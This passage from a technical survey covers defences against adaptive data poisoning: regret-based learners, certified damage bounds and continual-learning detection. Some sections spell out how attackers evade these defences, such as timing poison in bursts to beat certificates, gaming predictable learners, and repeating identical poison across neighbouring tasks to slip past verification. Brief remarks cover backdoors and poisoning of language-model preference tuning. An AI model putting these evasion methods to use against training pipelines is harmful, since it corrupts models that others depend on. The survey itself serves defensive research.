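Barreno and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind for poisoned training data. The learner combines the predictions of several classifiers, called "experts". In each round, it updates its rule for combining them, and the attacker then chooses the distribution that the next example comes from. The experts predict the example's label, and the learner incurs a loss if the combined prediction is wrong. In the iterated causative game, the defender could rethink its strategy every round. In this game, it decides at the start how it will update the combining rule and keeps to that decision, while the attacker can change strategy at any time.

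For some versions of this game, the learner's average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the experts do. An attacker then has to find poisoned data that works against all the experts, because the learner relies more on any expert that still performs well. If an attack succeeds, the designer can add a new expert that resists it. Barreno and colleagues thought such strategies could make an attacker's task harder even when the attacker controls all the training data.

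Low regret helps little if the best expert is bad. Several filters that learn word scores from the same mail would all fail against a dictionary attack, so the experts need different weaknesses. Barreno and colleagues separately tested one candidate, a filter that rejects any training message that makes it noticeably less accurate on messages with known labels. It rejected every dictionary message but only 7% to 25% of the messages in attacks on a single email, so a committee would need another expert for those attacks.

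The learner also needs the true labels to score its experts. Spammers who report spam as "not spam", as in the attacks on Gmail, could corrupt the scores as well as the training data.

### Reacting as well as the best fixed plan

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) uses multiplicative weights to show that a reactive defence can rival a proactive one. It considers a company's security budget and represents the company's network as an attack graph. Each node is a state the attacker can bring about, such as control of a web server, and carries a reward. Each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph, and the attacker collects the rewards along it.

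If the company spends d on an edge, the attacker's cost of using that edge rises by d/w, where w is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard that step is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare w to the width of a corridor, because a wider corridor takes more bricks to wall off to the same height. The attacker's return-on-attack is its total reward divided by its total cost, and the company tries to make this low enough that attackers go elsewhere.

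Suppose a web server worth 1 to the attacker leads to a database worth 9. The server's attack surface is 9, the database's is 1, and the company has 18 to spend.

| Spending | Attacker's best option | Return-on-attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9 on each | either stop at the server or go on | 1 |
| 18 on the server | go on to the database: reward 10, cost 2 | 5 |
| 18 on the database | stop at the server, at no cost | unlimited |

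The company would have to know the rewards and every possible step to find the even split in advance. The reactive company knows only which edges past attackers have used and the attack surfaces of those edges. After each attack, it raises the weights of the edges on the attacker's path, with larger increases for edges with smaller attack surfaces. It then divides its budget in proportion to the weights, spending nothing on an edge until an attacker has used it.

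Barth and colleagues compared this company with one that knows the whole network and chooses the best fixed allocation. For any sequence of attacks, the attacker's average profit is higher against the reactive company by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

B√(ln E / T),

where B is the budget, E is the number of edges and T is the number of attacks. Four times as many attacks therefore halve the gap. The return-on-attack also comes within any chosen percentage of what it would have been against the best fixed allocation, but the proof may require a very long game. For the two-edge network above, it guarantees a return within 10% only after about 570,000 attacks.

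No reactive defence can do much better in general. If an attacker chooses at random between two equally good routes, the company can't predict the next attack. But one route will end up with somewhat more attacks than the other, and always defending that route would have worked slightly better than reacting.

A reactive company can easily beat a proactive one that has misjudged the attacker. Suppose 20 servers look identical to the company, but only one holds anything worth stealing. A proactive company that doesn't know which one has to spread its budget evenly, and the attacker's return is 20 times what it would be if the company spent it all on that server. The reactive company finds the server by observing which one is attacked.

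The result depends on the company being able to survive individual attacks, move its budget freely, and see the path of each attack. Poisoning can violate the first condition, since a single backdoor may do its damage before the learner can act again. It can also violate the third, since a poisoner may leave nothing obvious to learn from.

### Attacks that another defence would have prevented

External regret compares the defender's losses with those that alternative defences would have had against the attacks that actually happened. Barth and colleagues want to discourage attackers, but they evaluate a fixed defence as if it would have deterred none of those attacks.

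The trimming game shows how a learner can have no external regret and still lose more than it had to. Suppose the attacker poisons softly after a round of soft trimming and hard after a round of hard trimming. The attacker loses nothing by poisoning hard against a learner that trims hard, because hard trimming removes all the poison anyway. A learner that always trims hard loses 6 per round. Soft trimming on the same data would have lost 11, so the learner has no external regret and no reason to change. But if it had trimmed softly all along, the attacker would have poisoned softly, and the learner would have lost only 3 per round.

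Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to capture this difference. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t. It depends on all the learner's choices so far, because the attacker may have reacted to any of them. The two kinds of regret subtract different totals from the learner's actual loss:

- External regret subtracts the total of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), for the best fixed choice y. The attacker reacts to what the learner really did, as if the learner had played y in secret.
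- Policy regret subtracts the total of fₜ(y, …, y), for the best fixed choice y. The attacker reacts to y from the start.

In the trimming example, external regret is zero and policy regret is about 3 per round. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. For example, a learner that keeps making a choice that provokes the attacker into doing maximum damage, whatever the learner does next, loses as much as possible but has almost no external regret.

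A learner can also have zero policy regret but high external regret. In the vehicle game, suppose that defending adds 0.3 to the learner's loss, an undefended attack adds 0.8 on average, and the attacker strikes only if the defence was off in the previous round. A learner that always defends faces no attacks and loses 0.3 per round, while one that never defends loses 0.8, so always defending has zero policy regret. External regret, however, is calculated as if there would still have been no attacks with the defence off. Never defending would then have had zero loss, so the learner's external regret is 0.3 per round. Multiplicative weights would therefore gradually abandon the defence, even though it was preventing attacks.

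Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a learner sometimes cannot have both low external regret and low policy regret. They constructed an opponent with a two-round memory against which any learner that drives one kind of average regret to zero keeps the other high. They also found a large class of games in which the conflict disappears. If both players use algorithms with low external regret, and the last few rounds have little effect on either algorithm's next move, both players also have low policy regret. Multiplicative weights meets this condition, so it is a reasonable defence against an attacker who adapts gradually with a similar algorithm, but not necessarily against one who reacts sharply to each move.

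### How long the attacker remembers

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every attacker with an unlimited memory, as Arora and colleagues proved in 2012. In the first round, the learner picks some filter, y, with a probability p greater than zero, and the attacker does no damage. If the learner picked y, the attacker does maximum damage, a loss of 1, in every later round. Otherwise it never does any damage. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while any other filter, used throughout, would have lost nothing. A learner that starts by choosing between two filters at random expects to lose half the maximum. Its external regret is zero, because all filters have the same loss in each round.

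The learner can't recover because the attacker never forgives the first move. If the attacker reacts only to the last m rounds, the learner can make a fresh start by waiting. Arora and colleagues turned this into a general method:

1. Divide the game into batches of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, let an ordinary low-regret algorithm pick a filter, and use that filter for the whole batch.
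3. At the end of the batch, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the batch had been a single round.

Once a batch is m rounds old, the attacker remembers only the current filter and responds as if the learner had always used it. Only the first m rounds of each batch can give a false impression. If the ordinary algorithm has external regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

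Longer batches contain a smaller share of misleading rounds but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When R(J) grows as √J, the best batch length grows as the cube root of T, and policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Average policy regret per round still goes to zero, but more slowly than the original algorithm's average external regret. Later research proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general when its only feedback is the loss of the choice it made.

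That limited view is realistic for poisoning, because a learner can run old data through a different filter but can't observe what the attacker would have sent in response.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With two filters, an attacker who remembers three rounds, and the standard algorithm that Arora and colleagues use, the bound on policy regret is about 0.6 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.06 after a million, where 1 is the worst possible loss. A filter that retrains weekly would need 19 years to reach 1,000 rounds.

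### When the model carries over

Waiting makes the attacker forget, but it doesn't remove the poison that a retrained model carries over from earlier batches. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in Markov games, which can model this carryover. Each episode begins in the same state and lasts H steps, and a policy specifies the learner's action in every state at every step. This setup fits a company that repeatedly trains from the same clean base model, in H stages, better than one that updates a single model indefinitely.

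They proved how hard the problem is for four kinds of opponent, of which only the last allows efficient learning.

| Opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| Remembers everything | policy regret can grow in proportion to T |
| Ignores past episodes but may change its behaviour arbitrarily | the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H |
| Has a limited memory and a fixed response rule | the learner may have to try almost every policy |
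| Has a limited memory and a fixed, "consistent" response rule | policy regret grows as √T |

The number of policies is usually enormous. With two possible filters, ten states and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion.

A consistent opponent responds the same way to any two policies that agree on what to do in the current state at the current step. The learner can therefore predict the response to a new policy from episodes in which it did the same thing in the same state at the same step. The resulting √T rate is better than T^(2/3) because the opponent's response rule never changes, so what the learner knows about it stays accurate.

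Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that self-interested opponents have reason to be consistent, while a purely malicious one may not be. But a poisoner who plans ahead will often be inconsistent, because its best move now depends on the filter it will face several steps later. Two policies that agree today but differ later can therefore draw different poison today. The spammer who slowly raises a length limit to get one long message through is one example of such a planner. The algorithms also have to search through all the policies, which would be impractical even in the small example above.

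Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended the theory to learners that can't see the state. A company rarely knows how badly poison has already affected its model, so this is closer to its real position. The algorithm works in periods of up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes:

1. It finds all the models of the game and the opponent that fit the past data reasonably well.
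2. It chooses the policy that does best under the most favourable of these models.
3. It plays that policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent forgets earlier policies.
4. It keeps playing the policy and collects data. If the data contradict the favourable model, it ends the period early.

A model can look favourable simply because the learner has little evidence about it. Without the test in the last step, the learner could follow a bad policy for a large part of the game.

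Policy regret again grows as about √T. Arora proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even if the learner sees everything and the opponent never reacts. The √T guarantee requires an opponent with a limited memory and a fixed response rule, whose behaviour changes only slightly when the learner's policy changes slightly. The learner's observations must also reveal the differences between possible worlds within a few steps. A backdoor can violate this condition because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The two worlds in Kearns and Li's proof can also violate it because they produce identical training data.

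### Predictable learners

All these guarantees depend on the learner responding to its history in the right way. The simplest response is to choose whatever would have worked best so far, and an attacker can exploit it without much effort. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, give an example from a security game. There are two targets, and the attacker hits either one or both in each round. Only two of the defender's plans matter:

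| Defender's plan | Payoff if the attacker hits one target | Payoff if it hits both |
|---|---|---|
| A: always guard target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| B: guard target 1 a third of the time, otherwise target 2 | 7/12 | 1/2 |

Plan A does better than plan B if the attacker hits both targets in more than ten rounds out of 13. The attacker repeats a 13-round cycle, hitting one target in the second, sixth and tenth rounds and both targets in the other ten. This keeps the two plans' records almost equal. Each time plan A has the better record, the attacker hits one target, which is when plan A does badly. The defender then switches to plan B, and the attacker hits both targets until plan A is ahead again.

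Using either plan throughout would earn 6.75 per cycle. The defender who switches earns at most 4.5, so its regret grows by at least 2.25 every cycle and its average never improves. Chen and colleagues count five wrong choices per cycle. They call a choice wrong if including the current round changes which plan has the best record. Judged by each round's payoffs alone, the defender picks the worse plan in at least 12 out of 13 rounds.

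The defender can avoid this by adding random noise to the record before choosing the best plan. The attacker can then no longer tell which plan the defender will choose when the record is close, and expected regret grows only as √T. For this game, the guarantee is about 14√T, which is lower than the predictable defender's regret only after about 6,400 rounds. The noisy defender's actual regret may be much lower than this guarantee.

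This regret measure lies between external and policy regret. It accounts for attackers choosing different targets when the defence changes, but it holds fixed how many attackers appear, what they value and how many targets each one hits. It therefore doesn't count the benefit of deterring attackers altogether.

Randomising doesn't make a learner completely unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can still compute its probabilities. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, worked out what this knowledge is worth against multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game. If the learner adjusted continuously, the opponent could do as well as possible by playing the same mixed strategy throughout. A learner that updates once per round lags slightly behind, and the opponent can use the lag to gain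 up to

ηT / 2

more, where η is the learning rate, equal to ln(1/β). In some games the extra gain really does grow in proportion to ηT.

For example, suppose the learner looks for one of two kinds of poison in each round. It scores 1 if it picks the kind the attacker sent and −1 otherwise, and the attacker gains whatever the learner loses. At first the learner picks each kind with equal probability. The attacker sends the first kind, and the learner shifts slightly towards looking for it. The attacker then sends the second kind, which the learner is now slightly more likely to miss, and the learner shifts back. By repeating this, the attacker gains about η every two rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, it gains about 50 at η = 0.1 and 5 at η = 0.01.

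A slower learner loses less to this attacker but more to a simple one. If the attacker always sends the first kind, the learner takes a while to concentrate on it. Its total loss is therefore higher than that of a learner that looked for the first kind from the start, by about 7 at η = 0.1 and 70 at η = 0.01. Over 1,000 rounds, the two weaknesses are equally harmful when η is about 0.04, where each adds about 19 to the learner's loss.

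Many poisoning games, including the vehicle game, aren't zero-sum. Assos and colleagues showed that in such games generally, finding the attacker's best plan against a learner who always best-responds to the past is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large game. This protects the learner only from an attacker who plays optimally, and the attacker in the 13-round cycle did its damage with a fixed schedule.

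## Certified limits on the damage from adaptive poisoning

Low regret is little help if even the best fixed choice does badly. A certificate instead gives a proved upper bound on the damage itself, which holds for any attacker within stated limits, such as a maximum share of the data they can poison. Tests against known attacks can't provide such a bound, because the next attack may be one that nobody has tried.

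### Certificates for a single training run

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* covers a learner that discards every point outside a fixed region and then fits the model with the lowest total loss on the rest. The attacker knows the algorithm and the clean data, and adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones. For any model θ, the learner's loss is then at most about

(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ at any point the filter accepts).

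The learner's model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total can't exceed that of any other model θ. The loss of θ on a poisoned point is at most its highest loss on any accepted point. If θ has an average loss of 0.1 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any accepted point, adding 3% poison can't raise the learner's loss above about 0.16 (0.1 + 0.03 × 2). The bound is approximate because it assumes that loss is similar on clean training data and new data, and that discarding outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model.

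To search for a good θ, the method repeatedly finds the accepted point that hurts the current model most and updates the model on it. The lowest bound the method computes is the certificate, and the points it collects form an actual attack. If the updates come from an online-learning algorithm with low regret, the attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, which shows that the bound isn't overly pessimistic.

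The researchers first tested a filter that knew the true centre of each class. With 30% poison added, they certified an error rate of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised either error rate above 4%. The same kind of filter protected film reviews much less, and 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, they could still certify both image tasks with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, however, the attacker moved the filter and raised the error rate on the digits to 40%.

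This certificate covers every set of poisoned points, however the attacker chose them, so an attacker gains nothing by watching earlier models if the learner retrains from scratch on all its data with a fixed filter. But many learners update the current model as each point arrives. The argument doesn't apply to them, because their final model depends on the order of the points and may not have the lowest total loss.

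Later research has extended certificates to neural networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies gradient-based training against an attacker who knows the data, the architecture and the training settings. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers, so it certifies a model whenever no attack within the limits can succeed. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the usual single limit on the attacker with a region of safe combinations of limits, because changing one limit can affect how much of another the model can withstand.

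*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a system that moves through the space of possible parameters. A second neural network learns a boundary between the paths that keep the final accuracy acceptable and those that don't. Because this network learns from a finite sample of poisoned training runs, the guarantee is statistical. With a stated confidence, the chance that a new run violates the certificate's conditions stays below a stated level. The guarantee covers only attackers who alter the dataset before training begins.

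### Poison within a limited period

A limit on the number of poisoned points is hard to justify when an attacker can post as many as it likes. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attacker's time instead. It assumes that each data point carries a date the attacker can't forge. It then measures an attack by its duration (the time from the first poisoned point to the last) and its earliness (how long before the end of data collection the attack began).

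One defence trains a new classifier each month on the last n months of data and takes a majority vote among the latest k classifiers. An attack lasting τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers, however much poison it contains. Suppose n = 1 and k = 24, and 20 classifiers label a headline "politics" while four label it "travel". An attack lasting seven months can change at most seven votes, so "politics" would still win by at least 13 to 11. An eight-month attack could produce a tie.

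Wang and Feizi tested the defence on about 192,000 *HuffPost* headlines in 41 categories, published between 2012 and 2017. A single classifier trained on the latest month chose the right category 54% of the time, and the vote with n = 1 and k = 24 was almost as accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote's result was provably safe from attacks that lasted up to six to nine months or began up to eight to eleven months earlier.

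Bose and colleagues class this as protection against a static attacker, because the threat model describes a single change to a stored dataset. But the proof holds for any poison within the period, including poison the attacker chose after seeing each month's classifier, because each classifier is trained from scratch and earlier poison can affect it only through the stored data. The guarantee lapses if the attacker stays too long, which an adaptive attacker may have good reason to do.

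### The attacker's long-run problem

Bose and colleagues set out to certify learners whose model carries over from one round to the next, against an attacker who sees every update and never leaves. As before, the state is the current parameters θ, and the attacker supplies each new point with probability ε. The attacker chooses these points from a fixed set of allowed values to maximise its long-run average gain, such as the model's prediction error.

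A much simpler system shows how to calculate the best it can do. Suppose a filter is always either sound or compromised, and the attacker gains 1 in every round in which it is compromised. An attack compromises a sound filter with probability 0.1, and honest data repair a compromised one with probability 0.4. Let x be the share of rounds in which the filter is compromised. In the long run, the filter must become compromised as often as it recovers, so

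0.1(1 − x) = 0.4x,

which gives x = 0.2. The attacker therefore gains 0.2 per round on average, and it would gain less by attacking less often.

The general problem has the same form. The unknowns are how often the model is in each state and how often the attacker makes each move there. The attacker maximises its average gain, subject to the condition that the model enters each state as often as it leaves it. Both are linear in these frequencies, so the problem is a linear programme. However, a model's parameters can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't solve the programme directly.

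### Any test function gives a bound

Every linear programme has a companion problem, called its dual, whose solutions all give upper bounds on the original. Here, a solution of the dual is a test function λ that assigns a number to every possible setting of the parameters. Theorem 1 in the paper states that, for any λ, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most the highest value of

E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ)

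over all parameters θ and all allowed poison points z. Here ℓ(θ) is the attacker's gain at θ, and θ′ is the next setting of the parameters. The expectation E averages over the honest data and over whether the next point is poisoned.

The first two terms are the expected change in λ over one round. If the parameters stay within a bounded region, λ can't keep rising or falling forever, so its changes average out to zero. Adding them to the attacker's gain therefore doesn't change the long-run average. That average can't exceed the highest value in any single round.

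In the two-state example, let λ be 0 for a sound filter and v for a compromised one.

| v | Value when sound | Value when compromised | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

All four bounds are valid, and v = 2 gives the exact answer. A poorly chosen test function loosens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it, so the learner can look for a good one without having to find the best. Under a further condition called strong duality, the best test function always gives the exact answer.

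### A worked example

The same method works on paper for a learner that tracks an average. The following calculation is an illustration, with an update rule taken from Bose and colleagues but a simpler aim for the attacker. When a point z arrives, the learner changes its estimate to

θ′ = (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the strength of an l2 penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Honest points average μ. The attacker can send anything between −R and R, and it wants the estimate to be as high as possible, so its gain is θ itself.

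1. Take a linear test function, λ(θ) = cθ.
2. The expression in Theorem 1 becomes θ(1 − cη(1 + σ)) + cη(εz + (1 − ε)μ).
3. Choose c = 1/(η(1 + σ)). The first term disappears, so the bound no longer depends on where the estimate is.
4. The rest is highest when the attacker sends z = R.

The average estimate is therefore at most

(εR + (1 − ε)μ) / (1 + σ).

With ε = 0.05, R = 10 and μ = 0, the bound is 0.5 without the penalty and 0.4 with σ = 0.25. The bound is exact because an attacker who always sends 10 achieves it. The learning rate cancels out, as it did for the message-length filter.

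The penalty has a cost when the true average isn't zero. For μ = 1, the average estimates are as follows.

| | No penalty | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0.8 |
| All poison at 10 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| All poison at −10 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The penalty pulls a clean estimate down to 0.8. It also helps an attacker who wants the estimate too low, so the largest error an attacker can cause rises from 0.55 to 0.64.

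An attacker that only wants the estimate to be wrong could push it up for a month and down for the next, leaving the average at zero. A limit on the average estimate wouldn't rule this out, so Bose and colleagues measure the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean, using quadratic test functions. Finding the best of these functions is a convex problem, a kind that standard software solves reliably.

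### Preparing for data the learner hasn't seen

To compute a certificate, the learner needs to know how honest data behave, but an online learner has to choose its settings before most of the data arrive. Bose and colleagues have it practise on a family of data distributions that it might plausibly face. It chooses the settings that minimise the average, over this family, of

(loss without an attack) + κ × (certified loss under attack),

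where κ determines how much weight the learner gives to security.

In the worked example, suppose the learner expects a true mean of either 0.2 or −0.2, and measures loss by the error in the average estimate. Without the penalty, the loss is 0 if there is no attack and at most 0.51 if there is one. With the penalty at σ = 0.25, these become 0.04 and 0.45. At κ = 1, the totals are 0.51 without the penalty and 0.49 with it, so the penalty is slightly better. If the learner instead expects a mean of 1 or −1, the totals are 0.55 without the penalty and 0.84 with it, so it should leave the penalty out. The learner can make this choice before any poison arrives and without guessing the attacker's strategy, but it does have to guess what honest data will look like.

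### The experiments

In the first experiment, the learner estimated a mean in 20 dimensions and added random noise to each update as a defence. Bose and colleagues tuned the noise on ten randomly generated distributions and tested it on 50 more from the same source, against an attacker who responded to each update. They compared noise whose strength could vary by direction, noise of equal strength in all directions, and no noise. They report in graphs that their tuned defence had a significantly lower squared error than no defence across a range of learning rates and poisoning rates.

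The method as printed can't explain that improvement, because noise shouldn't help here. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't stop the attacker from moving the estimate, and its variation adds to the squared error. In the paper's formulas, both the loss without an attack and the certified loss rise with the amount of noise, so the tuning procedure should choose none. The printed constraint on the test function also has a sign error. With the sign corrected, no quadratic function would fail the constraint automatically.

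The classification experiments use a penalty instead of noise. Bose and colleagues trained linear classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. A pretrained network first reduced each image to 30 features. For MNIST, they tuned the learning rate and the penalty on four pairs of digits, such as 4 against 9, and then tested the classifier on a different pair, 1 against 7. They tried five values each for the learning rate and the penalty, at poisoning rates from 1% to 5%.

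They measured damage by the hinge loss, which is zero for a confident correct answer and grows as a wrong answer becomes more confident. The penalty alone guarantees a loss of at most 1 + 1/σ, because it limits the size of the parameters. At σ = 0.06, the strongest penalty they tried, this bound is almost 18. A classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, so a useful certificate has to be much lower than this bound.

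Bose and colleagues ran three attacks against these classifiers. Two adjusted each poisoned point to increase the model's loss, and the third flipped labels. The loss under the strongest attack was always below the certificate, as an upper bound requires. The true worst-case loss lies between that attack's loss and the certificate. The attacks may have caused much less than the worst-case loss because, like Zhang and colleagues' greedy attackers, none planned many rounds ahead.

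A final experiment used HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of language-model answers. The learner trained a linear model to predict how helpful or correct people would find an answer, using 30 features from a pretrained language model. Poorly chosen settings raised the certificates and made the model more vulnerable to the attacks. This is some evidence that certificates can guide the choice of settings even when they are too loose to be reassuring.

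### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate assumes that poison arrives at random. An attacker who can choose its timing may do much more damage with the same share of the data. Suppose the average-tracking learner has η = 0.1 and no penalty, every honest point is 0, and poison lies between −10 and 10. If each point is poisoned with probability 5%, the best quadratic test function limits the average squared error to about 0.64. If the attacker instead sends 50 poisoned points in a row in every 1,000 rounds, all at 10, poison is still 5% of the data, but the average squared error is about 4.1, more than six times the certified limit.

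A low long-run average can also hide a short period of severe losses. A filter that works for 51 weeks of the year and fails completely in the remaining week has an average loss of only about 2%, but a targeted attacker may need only that week.

The bound also depends on which poison points are allowed. In the worked example with μ = 0, raising R from 10 to 100 raises the bound from 0.5 to 5, so some filter has to keep extreme points out. For mean estimation, Bose and colleagues assume that all poison lies within a fixed distance of the true mean, so the certificate doesn't cover a filter that the poison can shift, such as the message-length filter.

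So far, the method gives practical certificates only for estimating means and training linear classifiers. The theorem applies to any update rule, but for a large neural network it is hard to find a useful test function and prove its highest value over all possible parameters. Bose and colleagues suggest that AI might help find test functions, since AI systems have already found similar functions for proving that physical systems are stable.

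*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) avoids the search by restricting how the learner uses its data. It gives a guarantee for a method of tuning language models on user preferences. If an attacker alters up to m preferences in each round, the chance that the final model changes at all is at most

(2m + 1)b / √(2πs),

where s is the number of users and b depends on the tuning procedure. The bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the whole system. With 100 times as many users, the attacker has to alter about ten times as many preferences per round to have the same chance of success. Once the formula exceeds 1, however, it guarantees nothing, and it never limits how harmful a changed model could be.

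## Which attack patterns a continually retrained model can survive

The certificates of Bose and colleagues cover a learner whose update rule stays fixed while the attacker adapts. A learner can also change its rule every round by choosing how far the latest data may move the model. Researchers have studied this choice in continual learning, where a learner trains on a series of tasks and must not forget the earlier ones, usually without keeping their data. When an attacker poisons some of the tasks, the model's error may or may not still shrink towards zero, depending on how many tasks are poisoned, how strongly, and whether the poison pushes consistently in one direction.

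### Keeping each model close to the last

A model that trains only on the newest task tends to lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its previous version. If the model is a single number w, such as the average message length, its new value minimises

(w − v)² + H(w − w_old)²,

where v is the newest batch's own average and H is the strength of the penalty. The result is a weighted average in which the new batch has weight 1/(1 + H). At H = 9 that is one tenth, as in the message-length filter.

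In a larger model, H is a matrix, so the learner can resist changes to some combinations of parameters more than others. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the best penalties for linear regression without an attacker. The penalty should grow with the amount of information in the old tasks. After 50 equally informative batches, for example, the next one should get a weight of about 1/51, which makes the model a running average. A learner that picks the best penalty for each task has almost the same error as one trained on all the data together. The rule closely resembles elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a popular method for neural networks.

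### Three dimensions of an attack

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, adds an attacker who knows the current model and the current task's data. In their zero-sum game, the learner chooses the penalty H for each task and the attacker chooses how to alter the data. Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways:

- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, T. It is infrequent if K stays below some fixed number however long training lasts.
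- **Strength.** M is the total squared change that the attacker may make to one task's data, on average. The attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Shift.** A shifted attack changes the average of the data. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages zero.

| Frequency | Strength | Shift | Can the learner guarantee that its error goes to zero? |
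|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by detecting and discarding poisoned tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, and better penalties can reduce the error faster |

### Why some attacks defeat every penalty

The first two rows come from an impossibility theorem that Hu and Duan proved using a model that is a single number, such as the average message length.

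In the shifted attack, honest messages average 100 words, and the attacker adds 50 words to the average of every weekly batch. If the learner gives new batches enough weight over time to correct a bad starting estimate, its estimate will also move to 150. If it gives them less weight, part of its starting error remains forever. The learner can't detect the shift from the data, because honest mail that had lengthened to an average of 150 words would look the same. A learner in a single round faces the same problem in Kearns and Li's two worlds.

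The learner can average out non-shifted noise if the noise doesn't grow too fast. The final estimate is a weighted average of T batches, and the noise adds at least M/T to its squared error, whatever the weights. If M stays at 100, this minimum is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000. If M grows in proportion to T, the minimum never falls. To sustain that growth, the attacker has to double the typical size of its noise each time the number of tasks quadruples.

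The theorem covers only methods that penalise changes to the model, not learners that store old examples or add new components for new tasks. Stored examples wouldn't help in the first case, though, because the attacker would have shifted those too. In the proof, the attacker can also poison every task, but an attack needs to poison only a fixed share of tasks to count as "frequent". If only 10% of the batches carry the 50-word shift, a running average ends up 5 words too high instead of 50. A learner that rejected odd-looking batches could do even better, though the attacker could always hide a small shift in the ordinary variation between batches.

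### Comparing each task with the one before

When attacks are rare, the learner can try to find the poisoned tasks and throw them out. Unusually large changes in the model are not a reliable sign of poison, because honest data also cause them when correcting earlier poison. In the following example, the learner starts at 100 words and gives each new batch a weight of one half.

| Week | Batch average | Model after update | Change in model | Gap between this batch and the last |
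|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 180 (poisoned) | 140 | +40 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | −20 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | −10 | 0 |

The honest batches in weeks 3 and 4 both move the model because it is still recovering from week 2. This recovery doesn't affect the gap between neighbouring batches, which the learner can calculate without storing any data. With a weight of one half, the gap is twice this week's change in the model minus last week's change. For week 4, that gives 2 × (−10) − (−20) = 0.

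Hu and Duan's method, task-to-task verification, computes a score that generalises this gap to models with many parameters. If the score rises far above its recent average, at least one of the last two tasks is probably poisoned. The learner can't tell which, so it discards both and returns to the model it had before them, which may mean losing an honest task. The exact method must store about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or three trillion for a million parameters, but an approximation reduces this to a small multiple of p.

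The guarantee follows from how much poison can stay below the alarm threshold. Let σ be the typical variation in an honest batch's average, and let α be the acceptable chance of at least one false alarm during training.

1. To keep false alarms that rare without assuming anything about the shape of the noise, the threshold has to grow with √T. According to the proof, a poisoned task can then shift its batch by up to σ√(T/α) without being caught.
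2. Each task has a weight of about 1/T in the final model, so K poisoned tasks can move it by at most Kσ/√(αT).
3. The squared error from poison is therefore at most K²σ²/(αT).

For a fixed K, this bound goes to zero as T grows, but slowly. With K = 10, T = 100 and α = 5%, it is 20σ², twenty times the squared error of a learner that used a single honest batch. Reducing it to 0.2σ² takes 10,000 tasks. If the noise has thin tails, as Gaussian noise does, a much lower threshold is enough, and the error still goes to zero when K grows with T, as long as K grows more slowly than T.

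The proof also overlooks a way round the check. It considers how each poisoned task affects the score by itself, but identical poison in neighbouring tasks cancels out. Suppose the attacker adds the same large shift in weeks 10, 11 and 12:

- Week 10 doesn't match week 9, so the learner discards both.
- Week 11 now has no predecessor to compare it with, and week 12 matches week 11, so both pass.
- Week 13 is honest and doesn't match week 12. The learner discards these two and returns to the model from week 11, which contains that week's poison.

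Later honest batches dilute the remaining poison, but the attacker can compensate with a larger shift, since the theorem doesn't limit the shift's size. The learner could make the trick harder by comparing each task with several earlier ones.

### Protecting the directions an attacker would choose

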